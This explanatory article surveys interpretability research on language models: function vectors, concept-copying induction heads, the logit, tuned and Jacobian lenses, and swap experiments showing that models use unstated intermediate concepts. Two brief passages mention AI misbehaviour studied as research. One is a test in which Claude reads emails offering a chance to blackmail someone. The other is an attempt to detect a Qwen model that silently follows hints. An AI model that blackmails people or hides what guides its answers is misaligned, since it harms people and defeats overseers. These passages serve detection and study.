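The function vector reproduced both the relation and the language or layout of its examples. The concept vector was more consistent, but concept vectors generally had weaker effects and did almost nothing on prompts without examples. So the heads that represent "opposite" most abstractly are mostly not the ones that make the model produce an opposite.

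How well function vectors work also depends on the position and the model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found effective vectors mostly at the colons just before an answer, and reports that attempts to get function vectors to work on prompts without examples failed in Gemma 3. Nadaf cites a study of 36 models in which reliability varied substantially between model families.

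### Copying tokens and copying meanings

To translate a list, a model has to identify the task and find the next word on the list. When it only has to repeat text, induction heads can find the next word. If a text contains A followed by B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and raises B's logit. This relies on a head in an earlier layer that adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of B records that A came before it. The induction head then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that such heads play a major role in in-context learning in general, beyond literal copying.

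But copying token by token isn't enough to turn "pommes de terre" into "potatoes", because the tokens of the two expressions don't match. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) propose that models have a second set of induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word.

To find these heads, the researchers used sequences of random tokens that ended in a word such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The input contained each sequence twice. Just before the word's second appearance, they saved each head's output and inserted it into a run whose first half had no "waxwing". They then supplied the token "w" and measured the change in the probability of "ax". A head that copies one token at a time would raise the probability of "w", but one that also raises the probability of "ax", one step later, has probably carried information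 about the whole word.

The two kinds of head attended to different positions. When Llama 2 7B was about to copy "windowpane", token-copying heads attended to its first token, "window", and concept-copying heads attended to its last, "ane". Earlier layers collect information about a word at its last token, as they do with "Merkel".

Feucht and colleagues then gave the model a list of ten words and the start of a matching list, for example of their English translations. They removed one kind of head by replacing its outputs with their averages over unrelated text. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

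| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little effect |
| Copying random tokens | Little effect | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |

Either kind of head can copy English words, so removing only one kind has little effect on copying. Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B behaved similarly, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia 6.9B. The two kinds of head were also harder to separate when every word was a single token, so token heads may help with pairs like "hot" and "cold".

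Without 32 of its token heads, Llama 2 7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat. Llama 3 8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Both models still had access to the meaning but no longer reproduced the exact tokens.

In translation experiments by Feucht and colleagues, concept heads determined the meaning of the output word, while the heads behind function vectors determined its language. The researchers took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". When they transferred the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model translated the original German word into English. The division isn't perfect, since in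 each of the Llama models, one head ranked first on both measures.

A function vector could contain a general signal to translate as well as information about the target language. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) found that a vector extracted from English translations into one language also improved the rank of correct translations into others, so the vector can't encode only "answer in that language". This seems to contradict Feucht and colleagues' result, but both of their prompts asked for a translation, so their experiment couldn't have revealed a signal the prompts shared.

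In *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) describe heads that attend to one word and raise the score of a related one. For example, a head might attend to "pen" and raise the score of "writing", because a pen is used for writing. They found 5 to 15 such heads for each of seven relations in InternLM2-1.8B, a small open model. The heads appeared during training at about the same time as the model's ability to discover patterns in examples.

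The researchers replaced the related terms with single letters and compared scores only among tokens already in the text, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads produce words missing from the prompt. The heads could pass this test by following relations expressed in the text, without any stored knowledge about pens. The OV tables that map countries to capitals are better evidence that a head can supply a word that isn't in the prompt.

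### Does the model translate through English?

Anthropic asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in each language and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, 20 of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual were active on all three prompts, but only 10 strongly influenced the answer in all three. Larger models shared more features between languages.

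The researchers could also change the parts of this computation separately. When they replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the correct antonym of "hot" in each language. The synonym replacement required about six times the features' normal activation, so it doesn't show that these features alone determine whether the model gives an antonym or a synonym under normal conditions.

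A more recent experiment suggests that the shared concept may be closer to English. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers a Chinese prompt for the antonym of 小 ("small") with 大 ("big"). The researchers applied the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation tends to make the model say, to the middle layers and found the English words "big" and "bigger", the Chinese answer, and the word "Chinese". When they swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the output changed from 大 to 长 ("long"). They conclude that the model "in some sense" thinks in English.

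But English may appear to dominate only because of how the lens works. The lens scores a token by the dot product of the activation and the token's direction vector, so tokens with longer vectors tend to get more extreme scores. If an activation matches "big" and 大 equally well, but the vector for "big" is 1.5 times as long, "big" gets a score 1.5 times as high. English tokens are common in training data and could plausibly have longer vectors. The lens also scores only single tokens, so it can't list a word that the tokenizer splits.

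The swap is better evidence than the list because it changed the answer, but it doesn't settle the question of English either. Suppose that each word's direction is the sum of a part for its meaning, $m$, and a part for its language, $e$. Swapping "big" and "long" then changes the activation by

$$k(v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}}) = k\big((m_{\text{long}} + e) - (m_{\text{big}} + e)\big) = k(m_{\text{long}} - m_{\text{big}}),$$

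where $k$ is the difference between their original strengths. The English part cancels out, and swapping the directions for 大 and 长 would have the same effect. Real directions won't divide this neatly, but the example shows how an English swap can change a concept that belongs to no particular language. The experiment is strong evidence that the model represents the meaning of the answer in a form that English and Chinese share, and weaker evidence that this form is English. Repeating the swap with Chinese directions in the same layers would help to distinguish the two.

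Models don't need English to develop representations shared across languages. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages and found the same shared structure when they left English out. In their models, processing became specific to a language in the later layers. English may still have an advantage in those layers. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the multilingual features for "large" were more strongly connected to English output words than to those in other languages. Those connections come from the model's weights, so the length of the lens's direction vectors can't explain them.

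## How can one read a concept inside the model before it is spoken?

An activation in a middle layer is a list of thousands of numbers, none of which is labeled "spider". A lens turns the list into words by scoring every token in the vocabulary, and researchers then look at the highest-scoring tokens. The three best-known lenses all calculate the scores with the model's own unembedding matrix, but they differ in how they treat the layers between the activation and the output.

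### The logit lens

The logit lens ignores those layers. A blogger who writes as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020, and Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give a formula for it. If $\Delta^m$ is everything that layer $m$ adds to the residual stream, the final vector is

$$x^L = x^\ell + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L} \Delta^m.$$

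The logit lens sets the sum to zero and treats the vector from layer $\ell$ as if it were the final one:

$$\text{LogitLens}(x^\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^\ell)\, W_U\big)$$

Here "norm" is the model's last normalization step. Merullo and colleagues used this method to observe "Warsaw" replacing "Poland" through the layers of GPT-2 medium.

The logit lens works to the extent that a middle layer already represents "spider" along the direction that the unembedding matrix assigns to that token. In GPT-2, the decoded predictions approach the final answer fairly steadily from layer to layer. But Belrose and colleagues found that the lens failed on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half of the layers was often the input token, so the lens would return "is" at the position of "is".

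The logit lens also favors some tokens regardless of the prompt. To measure this bias, the researchers averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the average of the model's final probabilities. In most layers of GPT-Neo 2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits.

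One cause is that models represent information differently from layer to layer. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the activations drifted gradually with depth and often changed sharply at the last layer.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for this drift with a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(x^\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(x^\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)$$

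The matrix translates the layer's representation into that of the final layer, and the vector stands in for what the later layers add on average. The model itself stays fixed. Belrose and colleagues trained $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_{\text{tuned}}\big)\right],$$

which measures how far the lens's probabilities are from the model's final ones. The trained lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family they tried. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it.

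However, a lens trained to predict the model's output can describe the activation poorly. In the prompt about the animal that spins webs, the model gives "spider" almost no probability as the next word after "is". Training therefore penalizes the lens for showing "spider" at that position, even if the concept is present, and rewards it for showing "8" as early as possible.

A linear map such as the tuned lens can often read out an answer before the model has worked it out. Suppose a middle-layer vector contains the concepts "spider" and "number of legs", but no layer has combined them yet. The lens could learn to add 3 logits to every small number if the vector contains "number of legs", and 2 logits to "8" if it contains "spider". Then "8" gets 5 logits and every other small number gets 3, so the lens shows "8" before the model has computed it.

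### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures cause and effect instead. Like the maps that Hernandez and colleagues made for single relations, it is an average of Jacobians. Here each Jacobian records how a slight change in the activation would change the model's final vectors:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\; i,\; k \ge i}\left[\frac{\partial x_k^L}{\partial x_i^\ell}\right]$$

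The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the average effect of the $a$-th number in the middle-layer vector on the $b$-th number in the final vector. The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, every position $i$ in those texts, and every position $k$ from $i$ onward. It includes later positions because a model may use a word several tokens after the concept becomes active. In practice, the researchers took derivatives of the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes added noise.

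To apply the lens, one multiplies the activation by this matrix and then by the unembedding matrix:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(x^\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(\text{norm}(x^\ell J_\ell)\, W_U\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. Apart from the normalization, the score of token $t$ is the dot product $x^\ell \cdot v_t$, where $v_t = J_\ell u_t$ is the token's lens vector.

The averaging is what separates a general readiness to say a word from the use of a concept in one context. Suppose we add a little of the "spider" concept to an activation. On the prompt about legs, this raises the score of "8" and leaves "spider" unchanged, because the model needs the spider only to find the number. Now suppose we make the same addition in 1,000 ordinary texts. Perhaps one of them happens to ask about legs, while 50 reach a point where the model could name an animal. With an effect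 of 10 logits in each of these cases and none in the others, we get:

| Where we measure the effect of "spider" | Change in "8" | Change in "spider" |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt about legs | 10 | 0 |
| Average over 1,000 texts | 0.01 | 0.5 |

A Jacobian computed from the single prompt would translate the concept as "8", but the Jacobian averaged over a set of texts translates it as "spider". The texts don't have to mention spiders, because the derivative measures how the output would change if the concept were slightly stronger.

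Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the study at Anthropic's request. His *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) gives a similar explanation of why derivatives work better than regression. Regression picks up everything that tends to accompany a concept by the final layer, including conclusions that later layers compute from it. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what the activation already contains.

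The three lenses gave different results on a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the network. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network.

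For a larger comparison, the researchers built six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts and checked how high each lens ranked those concepts. The Jacobian lens did best on all six, with a modest lead over the logit lens for two-step facts and a substantial one for arithmetic, rhymes and translation. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing when the next token was only a period or a line break. On two-step facts, removing the Jacobian lens's directions also changed the output about twice as much as removing those of the other lenses. The researchers chose the prompts themselves, and all the concepts were single tokens, which suits the method.

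The ranking reverses for next-token prediction, where the tuned lens is best, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens in most layers. The choice of lens therefore depends on whether one wants to predict the model's next token or identify the concepts it is using internally.

### The J-space and its size

The lens vectors outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream and together span the whole space, so one can write any activation as a combination of enough of them. To get a more meaningful set, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines the J-space of a layer as all the points one can reach with only a few:

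$$\Big\{ \sum_t c_t v_t \;:\; c_t \ge 0, \text{ at most } k \text{ of the } c_t \text{ are nonzero} \Big\}$$

In a plane with three lens vectors and $k = 1$, the J-space is three rays from the origin, even though the vectors span the plane. With more dimensions and a larger $k$, it is a union of cones. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in this set, and the rest of the activation lies outside the J-space.

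The researchers usually set $k$ to at most 25. To choose this limit, they approximated activations with one lens vector, then two, and so on, until another lens vector improved the fit by less than another random direction would. In the middle layers, the median stopping point was about 25 vectors. Those vectors explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Much of the rest seems to be information about grammar and other bookkeeping.

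Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate thoughts, because many vectors seem to represent a single category together. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After Claude had read the first few words in a list of 80 related words, the lens showed nearly all 80, including those it hadn't read yet. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present across the middle layers at any one time, and only one or two in a single layer.

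### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens has no single vector for a word that the tokenizer splits. When Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "black", and a reader had to guess the rest. On a prompt that required the concept of photosynthesis, the closest token it showed was "phot".

The study's appendix describes a template lens that can handle such words. For each of about 12,700 common words, Claude wrote short passages that break off just before the word would appear. The researchers ran the model on these passages and averaged its activations at the last position. If $\mu_w$ is the average for word $w$, $\mu$ is the average for all words and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the word's direction is

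$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu_w - \mu).$$

The inverse matrix gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot, and the small constant $\lambda$ keeps the calculation stable. On 126 prompts with intermediate concepts of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens did much worse as the concepts got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens also learns from contexts in which the model is about to output the word, so, like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept. It also requires a word list fixed in advance and a few hundred runs of the model for each word.

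An "oracle lens" replaces the word list with two trained language models, one that proposes phrases and one that converts them into directions. In one example, a user had described taking a dangerous dose of acetaminophen. At the start of the user's next request, before Claude had replied, the lens produced phrases including "this dosage be toxic" and "that's dangerous!"

Even a list of whole words and phrases doesn't show how the concepts relate to one another. If a lens shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell from the list whether the model has represented the fact that spiders have eight legs or just three related ideas.

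### Methods that answer in sentences

Other methods use a language model to describe an activation. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, move the activation into a second prompt that encourages the model to put its contents into words. To find out what a vector at "France" contains, one could save it during a first run, then run the model on "The capital of X is" and replace the vector at "X" with the saved one:

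$$\bar{x}_{i^*}^{\,\ell^*} \leftarrow f(x_i^{\ell})$$

The bar marks the second run, and $i^*$ and $\ell^*$ are the position and layer where the vector goes in. The function $f$ can leave the vector unchanged or translate it for a different layer or model. The logit lens is the special case in which the vector goes straight to the final layer unchanged.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a prompt that asked for descriptions to follow how a model recognized "Alexander the Great". At the last token of the name, the descriptions changed over the layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. The method needed no training data, yet it did better than trained probes on 6 of 12 attribute-extraction tasks and about as well on 5 others.

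But the layers after the insertion can also add knowledge. If the model answers "Paris", the saved vector may have contained "Paris", or it may have contained only "France" and the later layers supplied the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore claim only that the model can decode the information from the vector with the help of those layers. Using a second prompt does rule out one source of error, because nothing else from the first prompt can reach the answer.

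Natural language autoencoders train two models for the task. In the version by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, a verbalizer turns an activation $x$ into a text $z$, and a reconstructor $R$ tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training rewards texts that allow a close reconstruction. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

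$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activation $\bar{x}$ and 1 if it makes no errors. The trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

In one case, these texts led researchers to a flaw in the training data of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The texts suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

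But the texts also contain false details. On a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Such errors are expected, because both models first train on summaries of the text that precedes an activation, and a model that recognizes the topic can fill in plausible details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated at neighboring tokens were more often true. They could check only claims about the input text, so it's unclear how often the autoencoder's texts are wrong about the model's reasoning.

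| Method | Output | What it requires | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Tokens | Only the model | Noise in earlier layers |
| Tuned lens | Tokens | A trained map for each layer | Shows the answer too early |
| Jacobian lens | Tokens | Averaged derivatives for each layer | Misses concepts without their own token |
| Template lens | Words | Passages for each word | Sometimes shows the answer too early |
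| Patchscopes | Free text | A suitable second prompt | Later layers add knowledge |
| Natural language autoencoder | Free text | Two trained language models | Invents details |

### Independent tests of the Jacobian lens

Nanda was persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate concepts and that the Jacobian lens gives partial access to it. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda built a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 texts. It recovered concepts in the multilingual prompts and in those with typos, but the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks mistakes in the replication or the weaker model could explain these failures. The results for two-step facts were ambiguous. Building the lens took few resources, which makes further replications easy. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a lens built from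 10 texts beat the other lenses. A public collection, *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, already contains lenses for eight models.

The review's main reservation is that the lens finds variables but not the algorithm that computes them. Seeing "spider" in one layer and "8" in a later one suggests an order of steps, but it doesn't show which heads or neurons computed "8" from "spider", or whether they used a stored fact about legs.

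Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean". In a preliminary finding, these tokens appeared in the lens when Qwen read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Pushing activations away from them made Qwen less likely to recognize a pun or continue a rhyme. The tokens may therefore represent the operation of working out what kind of text this is, though they could also just be a sign of confusion. The same lens would not show this concept in a model without the Chinese tokens, because an English vocabulary has no single token for the phrase.

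In another test, an independent experimenter, a self-described beginner, compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two small models. The Jacobian lens was worse at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. In the remaining layer, the two lenses were nearly tied, with average ranks of 220th and 221st for the right token.

I don't think this contradicts the original study, which also found the Jacobian lens to be the worst of the three at predicting the next token. It's harder to dismiss the finding that the lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, since it is designed to take later positions into account. But the experiment didn't include prompts with known intermediate concepts, so we don't know whether the Jacobian lens can find them in GPT-2. These models may also be too small to form many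 such concepts, and the logit lens works unusually well on them.

The experiment also showed that a lens can score well without extracting anything from the activation, because common tokens are often correct. After the experimenter set all but the largest 1% of the entries in $J_\ell$ to zero, the Jacobian lens scored best in 7 of 11 layers, but its top token across 60 prompts was always one of nine fillers, such as a comma.

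A commenter on Nanda's review tested whether the lens could detect hidden behavior in a version of Qwen2.5 7B that silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 on new examples, compared with 0.690 for a simple method based on word counts. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter set in advance, so the lens hasn't been shown to beat reading the transcript. On control examples without the hidden behavior, the lens scored 0.591, which the commenter describes as chance. But if chance is 0.5, as is usual for detector scores, the reported interval of 0.532 to 0.659 excludes it, and the lens may have picked up something unrelated to the behavior.

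### What a reading can prove

If "spider" ranks first in the Jacobian lens, the activation points in a direction that tends to make the model say "spider" in other contexts. This is evidence that the concept is present, but the strength of that evidence depends on a comparison, because the lens ranks the whole vocabulary and would return ten top tokens even for random noise.

The Anthropic researchers made such a comparison when they told Claude to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the top token in several layers was "orange". Across many such trials, the target concept almost never appeared without an instruction, so the copied sentence alone didn't explain it. But just mentioning the concept in the prompt had almost as strong an effect as telling Claude to concentrate on it. The lens therefore showed that the concept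 was active, but gave weaker evidence that Claude was following the instruction.

A concept can also be present without affecting the answer. When Claude read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether Claude had to name the language or just continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language Claude named but did not change how it continued the text. Testing whether a model uses a concept requires an intervention like this one.

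The model can also have information that the lens doesn't show as a word. Claude can continue a passage and break each line at the right width, which requires tracking how long each line is, but the lens showed no numbers while Claude did this. When Claude was asked for the length of a line in the same passage, numbers appeared at 20 positions, and it answered "46".

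## Does the model use concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer?

A model that completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it could have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin, which often occur in the same texts, and never represent Texas. Both explanations fit the correct answer, so researchers test them by changing the concept of Texas inside the model and checking whether the answer changes with it.

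### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, ran this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated its MLP layers with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts, and drew an attribution graph, which shows how the active features influence one another. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital-name features together activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also contained a shortcut that bypassed Texas, so both explanations seem to apply at once.

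Because the graph describes an approximation of the model, the researchers checked it on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker, the features for capitals in general hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

They then suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, which they had found by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the same prompt. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still contained "Dallas". The same method worked with places that aren't US states, but some required a stronger intervention.

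This shows that the model can use an unstated concept, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the cases where the method worked, and they say it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

The Jacobian lens makes such tests easier to repeat because it assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt about the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the lens in the middle layers, and they swapped it for "ant", just as they swapped "big" for "long" in the Chinese prompt. The swap adds $k(v_{\text{ant}} - v_{\text{spider}})$ to the activation, where $k$ is again the difference between the two original strengths. Swapping at every token position changed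 the model's top answer from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant.

The researchers repeated the test with 50 prompts that each required one unstated concept. They picked each replacement concept at random from the same category and counted a swap as successful only if the answer that fits the new concept became the model's top-ranked answer. The swap succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Merely damaging the activation would also change answers, but it would rarely produce the answer that follows from the replacement.

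*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reports a similar success rate of 52% for a Qwen model, so the effect isn't limited to Claude. The rates were lower, at 29% and 6%, in looped transformers, which pass their vectors through the same layers several times. In these models, the original concept persisted from one loop to the next, but a change made with a single lens did not. The low rates may therefore reflect a poor match between the lens and the architecture, so they don't show that looped models lack intermediate concepts.

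### Does "spider" already contain "8"?

The swap would also work if the lens vector for "spider" pointed partly in the direction of "8". Suppose that $v_{\text{spider}}$ includes $0.3\,v_8$ and $v_{\text{ant}}$ includes $0.3\,v_6$. Exchanging the animals would then also add

$$0.3\,k\,(v_6 - v_8)$$

to the activation. That is a weak version of exchanging the answers directly, and the model wouldn't need a second step to get from the animal to the number.

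To test this, the researchers applied both kinds of swap to different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. If the animal swap worked only through a hidden trace of the answer, it should start to work at the same depth as the answer swap. In the successful trials, the animal swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier. The model therefore uses the intermediate concept before it has computed the answer.

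In another experiment, researchers replaced the vector for "France" with the vector for "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The model gave China's capital, language and continent. If the vector for "France" had contained only a trace of "Paris", the swap would have pushed the model toward "Beijing" in all three cases. The vector could still contain traces of every attribute, so this experiment complements the comparison of layers but can't replace it. It tests whether many computations use the same vector. Because the prompts name France, it doesn't test whether the model can infer an unmentioned concept.

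The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question. The right answer came first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. The Qwen model in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* had a success rate of 42%.

Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly present in the lens. Countries were the most strongly present and the easiest to swap, while number words were weakly present and hard to swap. Either the model calculates with small numbers in a part of the activation that the lens doesn't capture, or it represents them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for words like "three".

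### Which part of the representation matters?

The lens vectors make up only a small part of how a model represents a concept. To measure the rest, the researchers built a representation of each concept without using the lens. For China, they averaged the activations from prompts that implied the country through different clues and asked different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts.

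The result was split into the J-space part, made up of 25 lens vectors, and everything else. The J-space part typically explained 10% to 15% of the variance. The table shows how often swapping each part changed the answer as intended on 90 two-step prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors of the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the representation | 61% |
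| Everything else | 28% |
| Everything else, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

The last row tests where the 28% comes from. After a swap outside the J-space, later layers could detect the new concept and write it into the J-space. When the researchers prevented this, most of the effect disappeared.

The definition of the lens doesn't guarantee this result. Lens vectors measure how an activation affects the model's output, and here they also determine how the model uses a concept that never appears in its output. The 6% probably understates the remainder's role. With the J-space part held at "China", the remainder can change the answer only if it outweighs a signal that still favors the old answer, so it could contribute on many prompts without changing the answer.

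### Several steps in a row

Some prompts require more than one unstated result. To complete "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model can calculate 21, then 42, then 49. At the last token in Claude Opus 4.5, 21 reached first place in the lens about 71% of the way through the network, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, showed that the three values affected the output at the depths where they appeared in the lens.

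A model that calculates an intermediate result also has to avoid giving it as the answer. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==" with 27. The features for "4 + 5" promoted the output "9" by default. But when other features indicated that a multiplication followed, the addition features also activated features that used 9 as an input to the next step. The model can therefore use the same addition features whether the sum is the final answer or an intermediate step.

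Claude can also calculate while it writes about something else. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an arithmetic version of the citrus-fruit test, in which Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying the same sentence. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

The hidden concept can also be a decision. In another prompt, Claude read that it had last chosen option A and that the outcome had made it either happy or sad. It then had to consider whether to repeat or switch, and answer with a single letter. The prompt named both strategies but didn't say which to follow. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" after a happy outcome and "switch" after a sad one. Exchanging these concepts reversed the choice in both directions.

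### Planning a rhyme

When a model writes a rhyming couplet, it can choose the last word of the second line before it starts the line. The word eventually appears in the output, but the model already uses it while writing the words before it.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and chose different words in the middle to lead up to it. Suppressing the features at other positions did not have this effect.

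They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the method may have missed some features.

A swap in Sonnet 4.5 gives similar evidence. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", which we would not expect if the swap had only made "light" more likely as the last word.

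### Concepts that are present but unused

A concept visible in the lens may not affect the answer. For example, Claude continued a Spanish passage in Spanish even after the researchers swapped in "French". They also tried this swap with other tasks, changing only the question's tokens. The table shows the results for one passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
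| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language (it contains a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally visible in every task, but the swap reliably changed the answers only when the model had to name the language or infer something from it. For the other two tasks, the model must get the information elsewhere, perhaps from the Spanish words themselves, since the swap left the passage's tokens unchanged. Those words were also available when the model had to name the language, but its answers still followed the swapped concept.

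An experiment with line lengths gave the same result. When Claude had to state the length of a line, replacing every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties changed its answer from "46" to "65". When it had to give only the first letter of the number, the replacement changed its answer from "F" to "S". But when it continued the passage, the replacement didn't change where it broke the line.

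Even for a single question, the effect of a swap depends on where it is made. *MicroLens* (2026) repeated the Dallas experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the token "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento". In layer 25, "Texas" was also the top word in the lens at the last token of the prompt, but the same swap there made the model name a state instead of a capital.

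### Removing the J-space

If models use the J-space mainly for flexible reasoning, removing it should damage some abilities much more than others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers removed the 10 most active lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the vectors for the 10 tokens the model was most likely to output, so that they wouldn't simply block the answer.

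On two-step questions, accuracy fell from almost perfect to near zero when the band was widest. On ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less at most positions. Where they did change, they often no longer reflected something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The continuation was still plausible, but more generic.

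The researchers also tested the model on 14 tasks with the J-space removed. Removing it had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a text, or judging sentiment and grammar. But performance on analogies, translation, summaries, trivia questions, sonnets and a simple cipher fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

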